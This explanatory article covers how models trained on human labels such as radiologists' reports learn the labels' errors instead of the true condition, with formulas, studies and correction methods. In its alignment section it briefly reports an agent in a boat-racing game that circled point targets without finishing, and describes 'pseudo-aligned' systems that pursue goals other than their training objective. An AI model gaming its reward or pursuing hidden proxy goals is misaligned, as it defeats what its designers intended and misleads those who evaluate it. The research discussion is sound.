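# The gap between a model's intended goal and the human behaviour it is trained to imitate

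## The goal, the label and the gap between them

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of what people said or decided, although the organisations that build them want to know something else. In a standard example, a hospital wants software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its archive holds X-ray images, each with a radiologist's report. Engineers turn each report into a yes or a no for pneumonia, then train a model (a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules) to give the same answer. Training therefore rewards the model for agreeing with the radiologist, even when the radiologist missed a pneumonia.

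Nearly all software that automates the reading of X-rays is trained on experts' diagnoses, according to Kleinberg et al. (2023) in *The Inversion Problem*. Developers usually have these diagnoses but rarely have a biological ground truth. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement of a tissue sample. In lecture slides on heart disease, Obermeyer (2023) lists eye disease, heart tracings and digital pathology as fields that took up the same practice, and says that algorithms trained this way learn to automate human judgement.

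### Learning from labelled examples

These systems use supervised learning, which needs a large collection of cases, each with an input $X$ and an answer, called the label. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turns $X$ into an output $M$. Here $M$ is a probability that the label is "pneumonia".

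A loss function scores each output against the label, and lower is better. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the report says pneumonia and the model's output is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the output is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program repeatedly changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The formula includes only the model's output and the label, not the actual condition of the patient's lungs.

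A big enough model could memorise its examples, so developers hold some cases back, called the test set, and score the model on those. The held-back X-rays normally have the same kind of label as the rest, so developers compare the model's predictions with what radiologists said about those X-rays, as Kleinberg et al. describe. This guards against memorising but doesn't check whether the label was well chosen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a research summary, calls this a "label-matching" conception of accuracy and says it is largely why badly chosen labels go unnoticed.

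### Target, human label and output

It helps to distinguish three quantities. The target, $Y^*$, is what the system should find out, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The human label, $H$, is the judgement a person recorded. The model output, $M$, is what the trained model gives for the case.

The symbol $Y^*$ comes from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), where it stands for the target, which decision-makers care about but the data do not contain. The data instead contain a proxy, a recorded quantity that serves as the label. A radiologist's opinion is one kind of proxy. Other proxies record no opinion about the input. Guerdan and colleagues list re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness and the cost of care for medical need. The gap is the difference between the target and the label.

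Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe a dataset of 4.7 million chest X-ray cases from the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015, involving 3,199 radiologists. One variable records whether the radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, which is $H$. Another records whether the patient developed pneumonia later, which is partial evidence about $Y^*$. This second variable can reveal missed cases, although some of the later infections may have begun after the scan, and it cannot show that a positive diagnosis was wrong.

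A model can go wrong in two ways. It may predict the label badly, which is ordinary prediction error, or it may predict the label well when the label differs from the target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that radiologists report it in 80 of them and in 45 of the 900 patients without it. The reports are then wrong about 65 patients, or 6.5%. A model that reproduced every report would score perfectly on a test that used the reports as labels, but would miss 20 patients with pneumonia. More X-rays labelled in the same way would not correct these errors, nor would a larger network, because the model already matches every report.

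Real models copy imperfectly, and the two kinds of error then combine. If a cutoff turns the model's probability into a yes or a no, the model's error rate about the disease has these limits:

$$|P(H \neq Y^*) - P(M \neq H)| \;\le\; P(M \neq Y^*) \;\le\; P(H \neq Y^*) + P(M \neq H)$$

Suppose the model disagrees with the radiologists' reports on 2% of scans. Its error rate for pneumonia is then between 4.5%, if every disagreement corrects a radiologist's mistake, and 8.5%, if every disagreement adds a mistake. A test score of 98% agreement is compatible with both rates. Where the model's error rate falls in this range depends largely on whether the radiologists' mistakes are random or tend to be the same on similar scans.

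All of this depends on first defining $Y^*$, which developers do not always do. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) criticises the makers of CheXNet, an early chest X-ray model, for claiming to diagnose pneumonia without specifying whether they meant clinical or radiological pneumonia. The two can differ in patients with suppressed immune systems, who can have the infection without the immune response that would make it visible on an X-ray. A careful reader with only the image can therefore get close to the target if it is a visible finding, but will miss some cases if it is infection.

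Expert labels also depend on whether radiologists label the X-ray image or the written report on it. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of label for the same images and presented a program that guesses the image labels from the report's text. The program's labels agreed with the image labels better than the radiologists' report labels did, by an average of 0.12 to 0.21 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. A developer who takes labels from reports is therefore training towards different answers from one who pays radiologists to look at the images again, though both could describe their labels as expert opinion.

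### A rule as the target

The target can be something other than a physical fact, such as whether a comment breaks a rule. A platform might want software to enforce its ban on harassment, using records of comments and moderators' decisions about them. $X$ is then the text of a comment, $H$ is the moderator's decision to remove or keep it, and $Y^*$ is whether it breaks the rule. If a user quotes an insult to report it, and a hurried moderator removes the comment even though the rule permits quotation, the label is "remove" but the correct decision is "keep".

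Someone has to decide such a case by rereading the rule in context. Careful people may still disagree, and no objective test, such as a biopsy, could settle the matter. Guerdan and colleagues nonetheless class the "toxicity" of a comment with a patient's risk of heart disease. Moderators and physicians reason about toxicity and risk directly, while datasets capture them only through indirect measurements such as annotations and test results.

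Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish this gap from the problem of missing information, where the human decision-maker knew something the model doesn't. For a moderator, that might be the rest of the thread. Without it, the model makes more errors in predicting the moderator's decisions. The gap between the goal and the label would remain even if the model received the whole thread and predicted every decision correctly.

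### When imitation is the goal

There is no gap when the aim is to reproduce a person's judgement, because $Y^*$ and $H$ are then the same by definition, and only prediction error remains. For example, a platform that wants to forecast next month's removals so that it can staff its appeals desk needs to predict what moderators will do, including their mistakes.

Kleinberg et al. illustrate this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns from what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders more bags and larger ones. It works very well if the goal is to increase eating, but with the same data and the same accuracy it fails if the goal is to serve the owner's well-being. The same is true of social media feeds. A company that wants only engagement can predict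 engagement without a problem, but for a company that wants satisfied users, engagement is only a proxy.

The gap depends on what the system is for, which people can disagree about, so nobody can find it by inspecting a dataset alone. A platform might maintain that its rule means whatever its moderators decide. The gap then disappears, but the platform can no longer call any moderator's decision a mistake. In the X-ray case, Kleinberg et al. choose the radiologist's considered expert opinion as the target, rather than the disease itself. They still find a gap, because a tired radiologist's report can fall short of that radiologist's own expertise.

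### From Kerr's folly to the alignment problem

The idea is older than machine learning. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) applied the idea to prediction in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Using examples from health care, they showed that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and they argued that this mechanism is harder to detect than others in the literature. The best-known example is an algorithm that predicted patients' costs when the aim was to find patients in need. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a policy article on that case, distinguishes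 an algorithm's "ideal target" from its "actual target" and recommends testing against both, because a good result on the actual target doesn't show that the algorithm does well on the ideal one.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, made the same distinction for programs that take actions. Such a program often learns by trial and error from a reward function, a formula that scores its actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces the alignment problem to differences between the reward function that designers specify and what the relevant people value. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program with points in a boat-racing game, the program circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

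Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. A buyer who orders 100 pounds of peas does not specify that they will refuse rotten ones. Contracts leave things out because nobody foresees everything, because drafting costs money, and because a court cannot verify some of what the parties care about. On this view, a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and seldom due to carelessness. The X-ray case closely resembles the verification problem, because the hospital would train on true disease status if it could, but nobody recorded it.

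In supervised learning, the labels and the loss function together serve as the reward function, since nothing else in training expresses what the designers want. This is why the gap can be called an alignment problem, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explicitly count bias in machine-learning algorithms as an alignment problem.

A formal model shows a limit of the comparison. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which cites Kerr, models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. In its example, the attributes are a content platform's ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all valued equally. Finite attention keeps the sum of the four squared values at or below 100. The best balance is 5 of each, which totals 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and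 engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, which totals about 14.1. The total rises at first but finishes below its starting level. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, including that the neglected attributes can fall far enough, optimising any fixed and incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off.

That theorem concerns a machine that changes the world, whereas an X-ray classifier does not alter the scan it reads. As the classifier fits its labels more closely, its error about the disease approaches the labels' own error instead of growing without limit. The gap in diagnosis is therefore milder than in the boat race, though it can be harder to notice because the classifier does nothing as odd as steering a boat in circles.

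The vocabulary varies between literatures. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, contrasts a "gold" reward with the proxy reward used in training.

| Source | What people want | What training uses |
|---|---|---|
| Guerdan and colleagues | target variable, $Y^*$ | observed proxy, $Y$ |
| Brookings | ideal target | actual target |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | utility function | proxy utility function |
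| *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* | gold reward | proxy reward |

Alignment researchers also study a different failure, in which the training objective may be good but the model pursues something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "pseudo-aligned" for a system that appears aligned on its training data while it optimises for something other than its training objective. For example, a robot that is rewarded for reaching the exit of a building, and trained where every exit has a green sign, may learn to head for green signs. No one will notice until it enters a building with green signs in other places. In the usual terms, given in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the "outer" problem is to provide well-specified rewards, and the "inner" problem is to ensure that the model learns desirable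 goals from them.

The gap between target and label belongs to the outer problem. An X-ray model that repeats radiologists' mistakes has met its training objective exactly, so improving it requires changing the labels. The robot's reward was correct in every training run, so it needs training in more varied buildings, not better labels. The two problems can still interact, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* lists rewards that are wrong in the same way across many tasks as one cause of misaligned goals.

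## What a model learns from imperfect human labels

A model trained to copy radiologists can avoid some of their mistakes. It gives the same output for all scans it cannot distinguish, even if radiologists labelled them differently. Mistakes in different directions therefore tend to cancel out, but the model learns mistakes that most radiologists make on the same kind of scan.

### The average label

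Suppose the label is a number, such as a radiologist's measurement of a tumour's width in millimetres. Squared loss charges the model $(H-M)^2$ for each case. The model gives the same output $m$ to every case with the same input $x$, and its average loss on those cases is

$$E[(H-m)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(H \mid X=x) + \big(E[H \mid X=x]-m\big)^2$$

Here $E$ stands for an average and $\mathrm{Var}$ for the scatter of the labels around it. Nothing the model does affects the scatter. The second term is zero when $m$ equals the average label, so the best possible predictor is $E[H \mid X]$. Any label is the target plus an error, $H = Y^* + (H - Y^*)$, and averaging both sides gives

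$$E[H \mid X] = E[Y^* \mid X] + E[H - Y^* \mid X]$$

The first term on the right is the best estimate of the target given the input. The second is the average label error across cases with the same input.

Suppose radiologists' measurements of tumour width have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and are also 2 mm too low when a tumour's edges are blurred. If the random errors are independent, averaging 100 measurements of similar blurred tumours reduces the random error to 0.3 mm, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.03 mm. Averaging doesn't reduce the 2 mm error, so a larger archive brings the model's estimates closer to a width that is 2 mm too narrow.

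With yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, the average label is a probability, $P(H=1 \mid X)$. Squared loss and the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use are both "strictly proper", and *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) points out that all such loss functions have the same optimum. So a model trained on X-ray reports estimates the probability that a radiologist would report pneumonia on seeing the scan. This equals the probability of pneumonia only where the second term is zero.

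The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters for chatbots trained on human preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks often tolerate many random errors in their labels, but that ordinary training does not remove systematic ones and a bigger dataset does not reliably help.

### Errors at a fixed rate

Errors in yes-or-no labels don't average out to zero, even when they are accidental, because a wrong label can only be too low for a patient who has the disease and too high for a patient who is healthy.

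Suppose that readers raise a false alarm on a share $a$ of the patients without the disease and miss a share $b$ of the patients with it, and that neither rate depends on what the scan looks like. A positive label then comes either from a sick patient whom the reader caught or from a healthy patient whom the reader wrongly flagged:

$$P(H=1 \mid X) = (1-b)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid X) + a\,\big(1-P(Y^*=1 \mid X)\big)$$

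$$P(H=1 \mid X) = a + (1-a-b)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid X)$$

In the earlier pneumonia example, the radiologists' $a$ was 0.05 and their $b$ was 0.2. A patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.8 gets an output of 0.65, and one whose true probability is 0.2 gets 0.2. The first output is too low and the second is right, but the patients are in the correct order. The formula is a straight line that rises with the true probability whenever $a+b$ is below 1, so the order is correct for every pair of patients. When $a+b$ is exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and above 1 the order reverses.

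Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing, in 2015, that the model with the best AUC on corrupted labels also has the best AUC on clean ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and notes that it holds even if developers don't know the error rates.

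Errors in the reports do lower the measured AUC. With the readers above, 125 patients in 1,000 have a positive report, 80 of them correctly, and 875 have a negative report, 20 of them wrongly. So 64% of patients with a positive report are sick, compared with 2.3% of those with a negative report. Scoring a model against the reports multiplies its AUC's distance from 0.5, the score for random guessing, by the difference between those shares, about 0.62. A model with a true AUC of 0.95 would therefore score about 0.78 and look mediocre, even though no model could rank the patients much better.

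Cutoffs are less robust than rankings. With these readers, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.6, so a developer who flags every patient above 0.5 will miss some who are more likely than not to be ill. A cutoff of 0.5 is correct only if $a$ and $b$ are equal. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, show the effect in a simulation with 60,000 cases. A model trained on the true outcome was right 77% of the time, and one trained on a proxy with both error rates at 20% was right 75% of the time. When the proxy instead missed 40% of true cases and raised no false alarms, accuracy fell to 51%, although the two error rates still added up to 40%.

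Errors of this kind mean that a model needs more data, but they do not limit it to the accuracy of its labels. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, where the true answers are known. Once, before training, the researchers changed some labels at random to one of the other nine digits. Their small network misread 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, about 20% of the images of a seven are still labelled "seven", while each other digit appears on only about 9% of them. The network can therefore still learn the right answer, because it is the most common label.

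The errors still made each label much less useful. Guan and colleagues calculated how much information a label gives about the truth and predicted that 60,000 labels of the worst kind would be as useful as about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. A hospital with a huge archive and careless but unbiased readers can still train a good model, but it might have trained an equally good one on a far smaller set of careful labels.

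### Errors that depend on the case

Human readers do not make mistakes at a fixed rate, since some tumours are harder to see than others. The formula still holds case by case, but $a$ and $b$ become functions of the scan. If readers raise no false alarms, it reduces to

$$P(H=1 \mid X) = \big(1-b(X)\big)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid X)$$

The model's output depends on both how likely the disease is and how likely readers are to notice it, so a low output could mean either that the disease is unlikely or that readers often miss it.

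In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, 60 are conspicuous and 40 are faint. Readers flag 95% of the conspicuous cancers and 25% of the faint ones, so they find 57 plus 10, or 67. If they raise no false alarms and the model can tell conspicuous cancers, faint cancers and healthy scans apart, then after training on the readers' answers it outputs 0.95, 0.25 and 0 respectively. How many cancers the model finds then depends on the cutoff.

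| | Cancers found, of 100 | Share of the readers' 67 that it flags | "False positives" by the readers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 67 | | |
| Model, cutoff 0.5 | 60 | 57 of 67 (85%) | 3 |
| Model, cutoff 0.1 | 100 | 67 of 67 (100%) | 33 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the model finds fewer cancers than the readers it learned from, because it misses every faint tumour and the readers catch one in four. Its true sensitivity is 60%, but measured against the readers' labels it appears to be 85%. At a cutoff of 0.1, the model finds every cancer, but the same test counts 33 patients as false positives because the readers missed their cancers. A developer who used this test to keep false positives down would choose 0.5, the cutoff that misses more cancers.

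The faint cancers are recoverable here because readers flagged some of them and never flagged a healthy scan. If readers had never flagged faint cancers, the model would output 0 for both faint cancers and healthy scans, and no cutoff could separate the two. Training on more scans labelled by the same readers would not change this.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the model can recognise faint tumours with certainty. Suppose instead that 160 harmless shadows look exactly like the 40 faint tumours. Readers flag 10 of these 200 scans, so the model outputs 0.05 for all of them. Any cutoff low enough to catch the 40 cancers also sends 160 healthy people for further tests. The true probability of cancer in the group is 20%, which might well justify those tests, but the model's output is only a quarter of that.

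The model can also rank patients wrongly. Another group of patients might have a conspicuous lump that is cancer in 40% of cases. If readers catch 95% of those cancers and correctly clear everyone without cancer, perhaps by looking at older scans that the model does not have, the model's output for this group is 0.38. That is higher than its output of 0.25 for the patients with faint tumours, all of whom have cancer. A clinic that used the model to decide whom to see first would therefore see the lower-risk group first.

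Variable error rates do not always have this effect. If readers miss fewer cases as the true probability of disease rises, the two factors in the formula rise together and the order is preserved. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves ranking guarantees for a family of such patterns, provided the two error rates sum to less than 1 for every case. A developer who relies on this result has to argue that readers' mistakes fit the pattern. Faint but certain cancers do not fit it, and the labels alone would not reveal them.

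### Copies that beat their teachers

A model can nevertheless be better than the person it copies, and psychologists knew this well before neural networks were trained on X-rays. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had studied each patient's scores on the scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in fitting, so each formula copied only one psychologist's judgements.

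The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated .31. Of the 29 copies, 25 did better than the clinicians they imitated. Most also did better on patients who had not been used to fit the formulas. When Goldberg fitted each formula on half of the patients and compared it with its clinician on the other half, 86% of the copies did better, and when he used only a tenth of the patients for fitting, 72% did.

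Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians have good and bad days. They get tired or bored, and they may rate identical scores differently on different occasions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. He made the comparison precise with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\quad r_{\text{copy}} = G R_e$$

$R_s$ is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the formula fitted to them. $G$ is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that the formulas fail to capture. For the typical clinician in the full sample, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The copy's correlation with the diagnoses is then .68 times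 .46, or .31. For the clinician, this is multiplied by $R_s$, which gives .24, and the term with $C$ adds about .05 for patterns that clinicians noticed but a weighted sum cannot express. The copy loses that insight, but its correlation is still slightly higher than the clinician's total of about .29 because it also removes the noise in the clinician's ratings.

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to that average reached only .33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached .46, though this figure is slightly inflated because Goldberg computed it on the same patients used for fitting. A formula fitted to the typical clinician's ratings had a correlation .03 higher than the clinician's own, and fitting to the diagnoses instead added about another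 .15. Goldberg also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if the judges share a misconception about what the information is worth, the formula will contain it too.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* later presented evidence that weighted sums predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, even when the weights come from imitating a judge or are all equal. If equal weights are enough, much of the advantage must come from consistency rather than from the expert's weights.

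The effect can be much larger when a model copies many people at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the humans would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all the players cover the same positions equally, such a model cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most likely move, which is in effect a majority vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most of their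 blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of diversity in its data.

For a yes-or-no label, a cutoff of 0.5 is the same majority vote. It raises the detection rate on the conspicuous cancers from 95% to 100%, because voting removes mistakes that only a minority of readers make. It also lowers the rate on the faint ones from 25% to zero, because a mistake that most readers make becomes the label in every case.

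Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the favourable case with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and held an independent false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% of the facts right. However, the experts' errors were independent by design, and Abreu and colleagues warn that people often share the same misconceptions about subjects outside their own field.

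They also describe a way around this that does not rely on errors cancelling. If people write mostly about subjects they know, most of the training examples on each subject come from people who know it, and a model that copies the examples learns those people's answers. Hospitals might get some of this benefit by sending the hardest chest scans to chest specialists, but they would lose it if they assigned scans at random.

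Guan and colleagues used disagreement between doctors to try to train a more accurate model. They worked with about 126,500 photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave a photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph a second time repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The usual approach trains a model on the average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead trained one network to predict each of 31 labellers' grades separately (30 individual doctors and a composite of the less active ones) and then averaged the predictions. On a test set that three retina specialists had graded by discussion, this reduced the error rate from 23.83% to 21.86%. Giving some doctors more weight than others reduced it to 20.58%.

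These weights come from comparing each doctor's predicted grade for an image with the grades from doctors who actually graded it. A doctor can therefore earn a high weight by agreeing with colleagues, and if nearly all of them overlook the same sign of disease, the method cannot detect the error. *REALM* (2026), which trains language models on answers from annotators of unequal skill, has a related problem. It estimates which annotators are unreliable and gives their labels less weight, but consistent mistakes partly mask who is unreliable. On the larger of two models, it raised accuracy by an average of 10.52% when annotators made random mistakes but by only 5.13% when each annotator was wrong in a fixed way.

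In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023) trained networks to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays from biased labels. They took 1,000 training images, half with pneumonia, and simulated biased readers by reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in one class. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 65% to 79%. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to flipped versions of the same image raised this to between 75% and 84%.

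This result is encouraging but narrower than the title suggests. Hibi and colleagues chose at random which labels to flip, so the errors did not depend on what an image looked like. Under the fixed-rate formula, if the dataset is large enough, such errors leave the correct ranking intact until so many labels are flipped that they carry no information. The penalty mainly stopped a network trained on few examples from memorising the wrong labels. Hibi and colleagues expect correction to be "near impossible" when all readers share a bias, for instance because the pixels around a lesion are ambiguous.

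### Recovering the target

If readers tend to err in the same direction on similar scans, even a cleverer method generally cannot work out the truth from the same archive, because different truths can produce identical archives. Suppose that readers flag a quarter of all scans with a certain kind of shadow. In one hospital, every patient with such a shadow has cancer, and readers miss three out of four. In another, a quarter of these patients have cancer, and readers use the medical history to identify exactly those. The scans and labels look the same in both hospitals, so a method that receives only those must give the same answer in both.

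Theoretical work confirms that better algorithms can do little to overcome label errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that when error rates vary from case to case, no method can guarantee a worst-case error below a floor proportional to the amount of label error. *Label Noise* (2024) finds that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee. Both results concern the worst case, so a method that makes a correct assumption about the readers can still do better, but that assumption has to come from outside the archive.

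The simplest assumption is that the error rates are fixed and known. A developer can then run the formula backwards:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X) = \frac{P(H=1 \mid X) - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a$ at 0.05 and $b$ at 0.2, an output of 0.65 becomes 0.60 divided by 0.75, which restores the true 80%. It is also possible to correct the loss before training. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the ordinary loss of an output when the label is yes and when it is no. Guerdan and colleagues build on an earlier method that replaces them with

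$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b} \qquad\quad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

If a patient has the disease, the label is yes with probability $1-b$ and no with probability $b$, so the expected corrected loss is $(1-b)\tilde\ell_1 + b\,\tilde\ell_0$. The terms in $\ell_0$ cancel, leaving $\ell_1$, the loss that the correct label would have given. The same happens for healthy patients, so on average the model trains as though it had the true labels. The correction in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) has the same denominator. Dividing by it also amplifies chance fluctuations in the data, by a factor of about 1.3 if the error rates add up to 0.25 and 10 if they add up to 0.9.

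Hospitals rarely know $a$ and $b$, and the archive gives only one equation for these two unknowns. Guerdan and colleagues describe several kinds of outside knowledge, which they call anchors, that can supply the missing information. One is a type of patient known not to have the disease, for example because a highly accurate test ruled it out. Any positive labels on these patients are false alarms, so the rate of positive labels among them is $a$. Another is a type of patient known to have the disease, perhaps because of a biopsy, among whom the rate of positive labels is $1-b$. A third is the true frequency of the disease in the whole population. If 12.5% of scans have a positive report, 10% of patients have pneumonia and $a$ is 0.05, then $0.125 = 0.05 + (0.95-b) \times 0.1$, so $b$ is 0.2.

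In Guerdan and colleagues' simulation, the corrected model was right between 72.5% and 75% of the time when it was given the true error rates, but only between 64.6% and 69.1% of the time when it had to estimate them from the data. In two of the five settings, poor estimates made the corrected model less accurate than one without any correction. The clearest case was the setting where both error rates were 20%, which meant the uncorrected cutoff was already in the right place.

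In a small verified sample, somebody has established $Y^*$ for cases that already have a label. Such a sample is more useful than a pair of overall rates because it can show where readers go wrong. A developer can use it to estimate $E[H-Y^* \mid X]$ directly for different kinds of scan. In the example with 100 cancers, the developer would find that an output of 0.25 always means cancer, and could lower the cutoff or recalibrate the model. If readers never flag faint tumours, recalibrating would not be enough, because faint tumours and healthy scans have the same output. The developer would have to train the model on the verified labels so that it could learn what a faint tumour looks like.

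If one patient in ten has the disease, a random sample of 1,000 scans is large enough to expose a serious blind spot, although not a subtle one. The sample would contain about 100 sick patients, and a miss rate of 20% among them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. For a subgroup of 40 faint tumours with a miss rate of 75%, the margin would be about 13 points. Rarer diseases need far more scans. The sample also has to include patients whom no reader flagged, because hospitals mostly biopsy people with suspicious scans, and checking only those people would reveal false alarms but no missed cancers.

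Hibi and colleagues recommend a cheaper version, in which several readers agree on labels for a small part of the data, which developers then use as a test set. This can expose the habits of individual readers but not a bias that the whole group shares, so they advise testing for that on data from elsewhere.

Developers can also relabel everything if a better labeller exists. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* for software that decides which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as the river or the money sense of "bank". The best published scores of specialised systems had stayed around 79% to 83% for years. Philippov and colleagues had leading language models relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that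 had not been relabelled. Since only the training labels changed, the old labels must have been limiting scores that had seemed to be limited by the systems' design.

The same study found cases that relabelling cannot settle. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers had an agreement score of only 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Philippov and colleagues conclude that some of the dictionary's distinctions are too fine even for experts to apply reliably.

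### Weighting the loss by the cost of mistakes

Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, and developers often build this into training. If they judge a miss to be 99 times as costly, they multiply the loss on positive cases by 99. For a patient whose true label probability is $q$, the best output under this weighted loss is

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

A probability of 1% becomes an output of 0.5, so flagging everyone above 0.5 now means flagging everyone with more than a 1% chance of a positive label, as the developers wanted. But Autor and colleagues found that training without the weights and applying the same formula to the outputs afterwards can give better results.

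They tested both procedures on a well-known set of chest X-rays, with five training runs for each. They weighted pneumonia 99 to 1 against every other class and scored both procedures by the weighted loss, which weighted training itself tries to minimise. Applying the weights after training gave a loss 6.96% lower on average than training with them. It also did 5.82% better on a measure that values correct classifications according to the same weights. The loss was also between 1.4% and 6.2% lower for three other chest conditions, though for two of them the value of the final classifications did not change. For photographs of cats in a standard image collection, the loss was 27% lower, but both procedures already classified almost all of them correctly. Leaving the weights out was worse than training with them, so the adjustment afterwards is essential.

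Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines which output is best for a given probability, and the weights set this correctly. It also determines how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell cases apart, and the weights can make this reduction smaller. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a 20% chance of a positive label and half have a 60% chance. A model that cannot tell them apart treats every patient as having a 40% chance. Learning to separate them lowers the ordinary logarithmic loss by about 13%. It lowers the 99-to-1 loss by only about 7%, because the best outputs for the two halves, 0.96 and 0.99, are almost the same. Since training works by reducing the loss, the 99-to-1 loss gives the model a weaker signal for learning to separate the two halves.

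Weighting does not always backfire. Autor and colleagues note that the weighted loss is more sensitive than the ordinary one when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, and that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are easy. Their experiments cover two collections of images, and in the chest X-rays the benefit for actual decisions ranged from nothing to about 6%. The practical advice, to estimate the probability first and bring in the costs afterwards, is still simple to follow because it requires no new data.

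Either way, the model learns the probability of the label. In the example with 100 cancers, weights of 99 to 1 raise the output for faint tumours from 0.25 to 0.97, and the model finds all 40 of them. If readers never flag faint tumours, the output is zero and the weights don't change it.

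## Diagnosis: why a clinician's reading is not the disease, and why test scores hide it

A clinician's reading of an image can be wrong because the image doesn't show the disease, because the clinician overlooks a visible sign, or because the clinician is tired and would have judged it differently on another day. A model trained on such readings can learn all of these errors. Developers then usually test the model against more readings of the same kind, so the test counts a copied error as correct.

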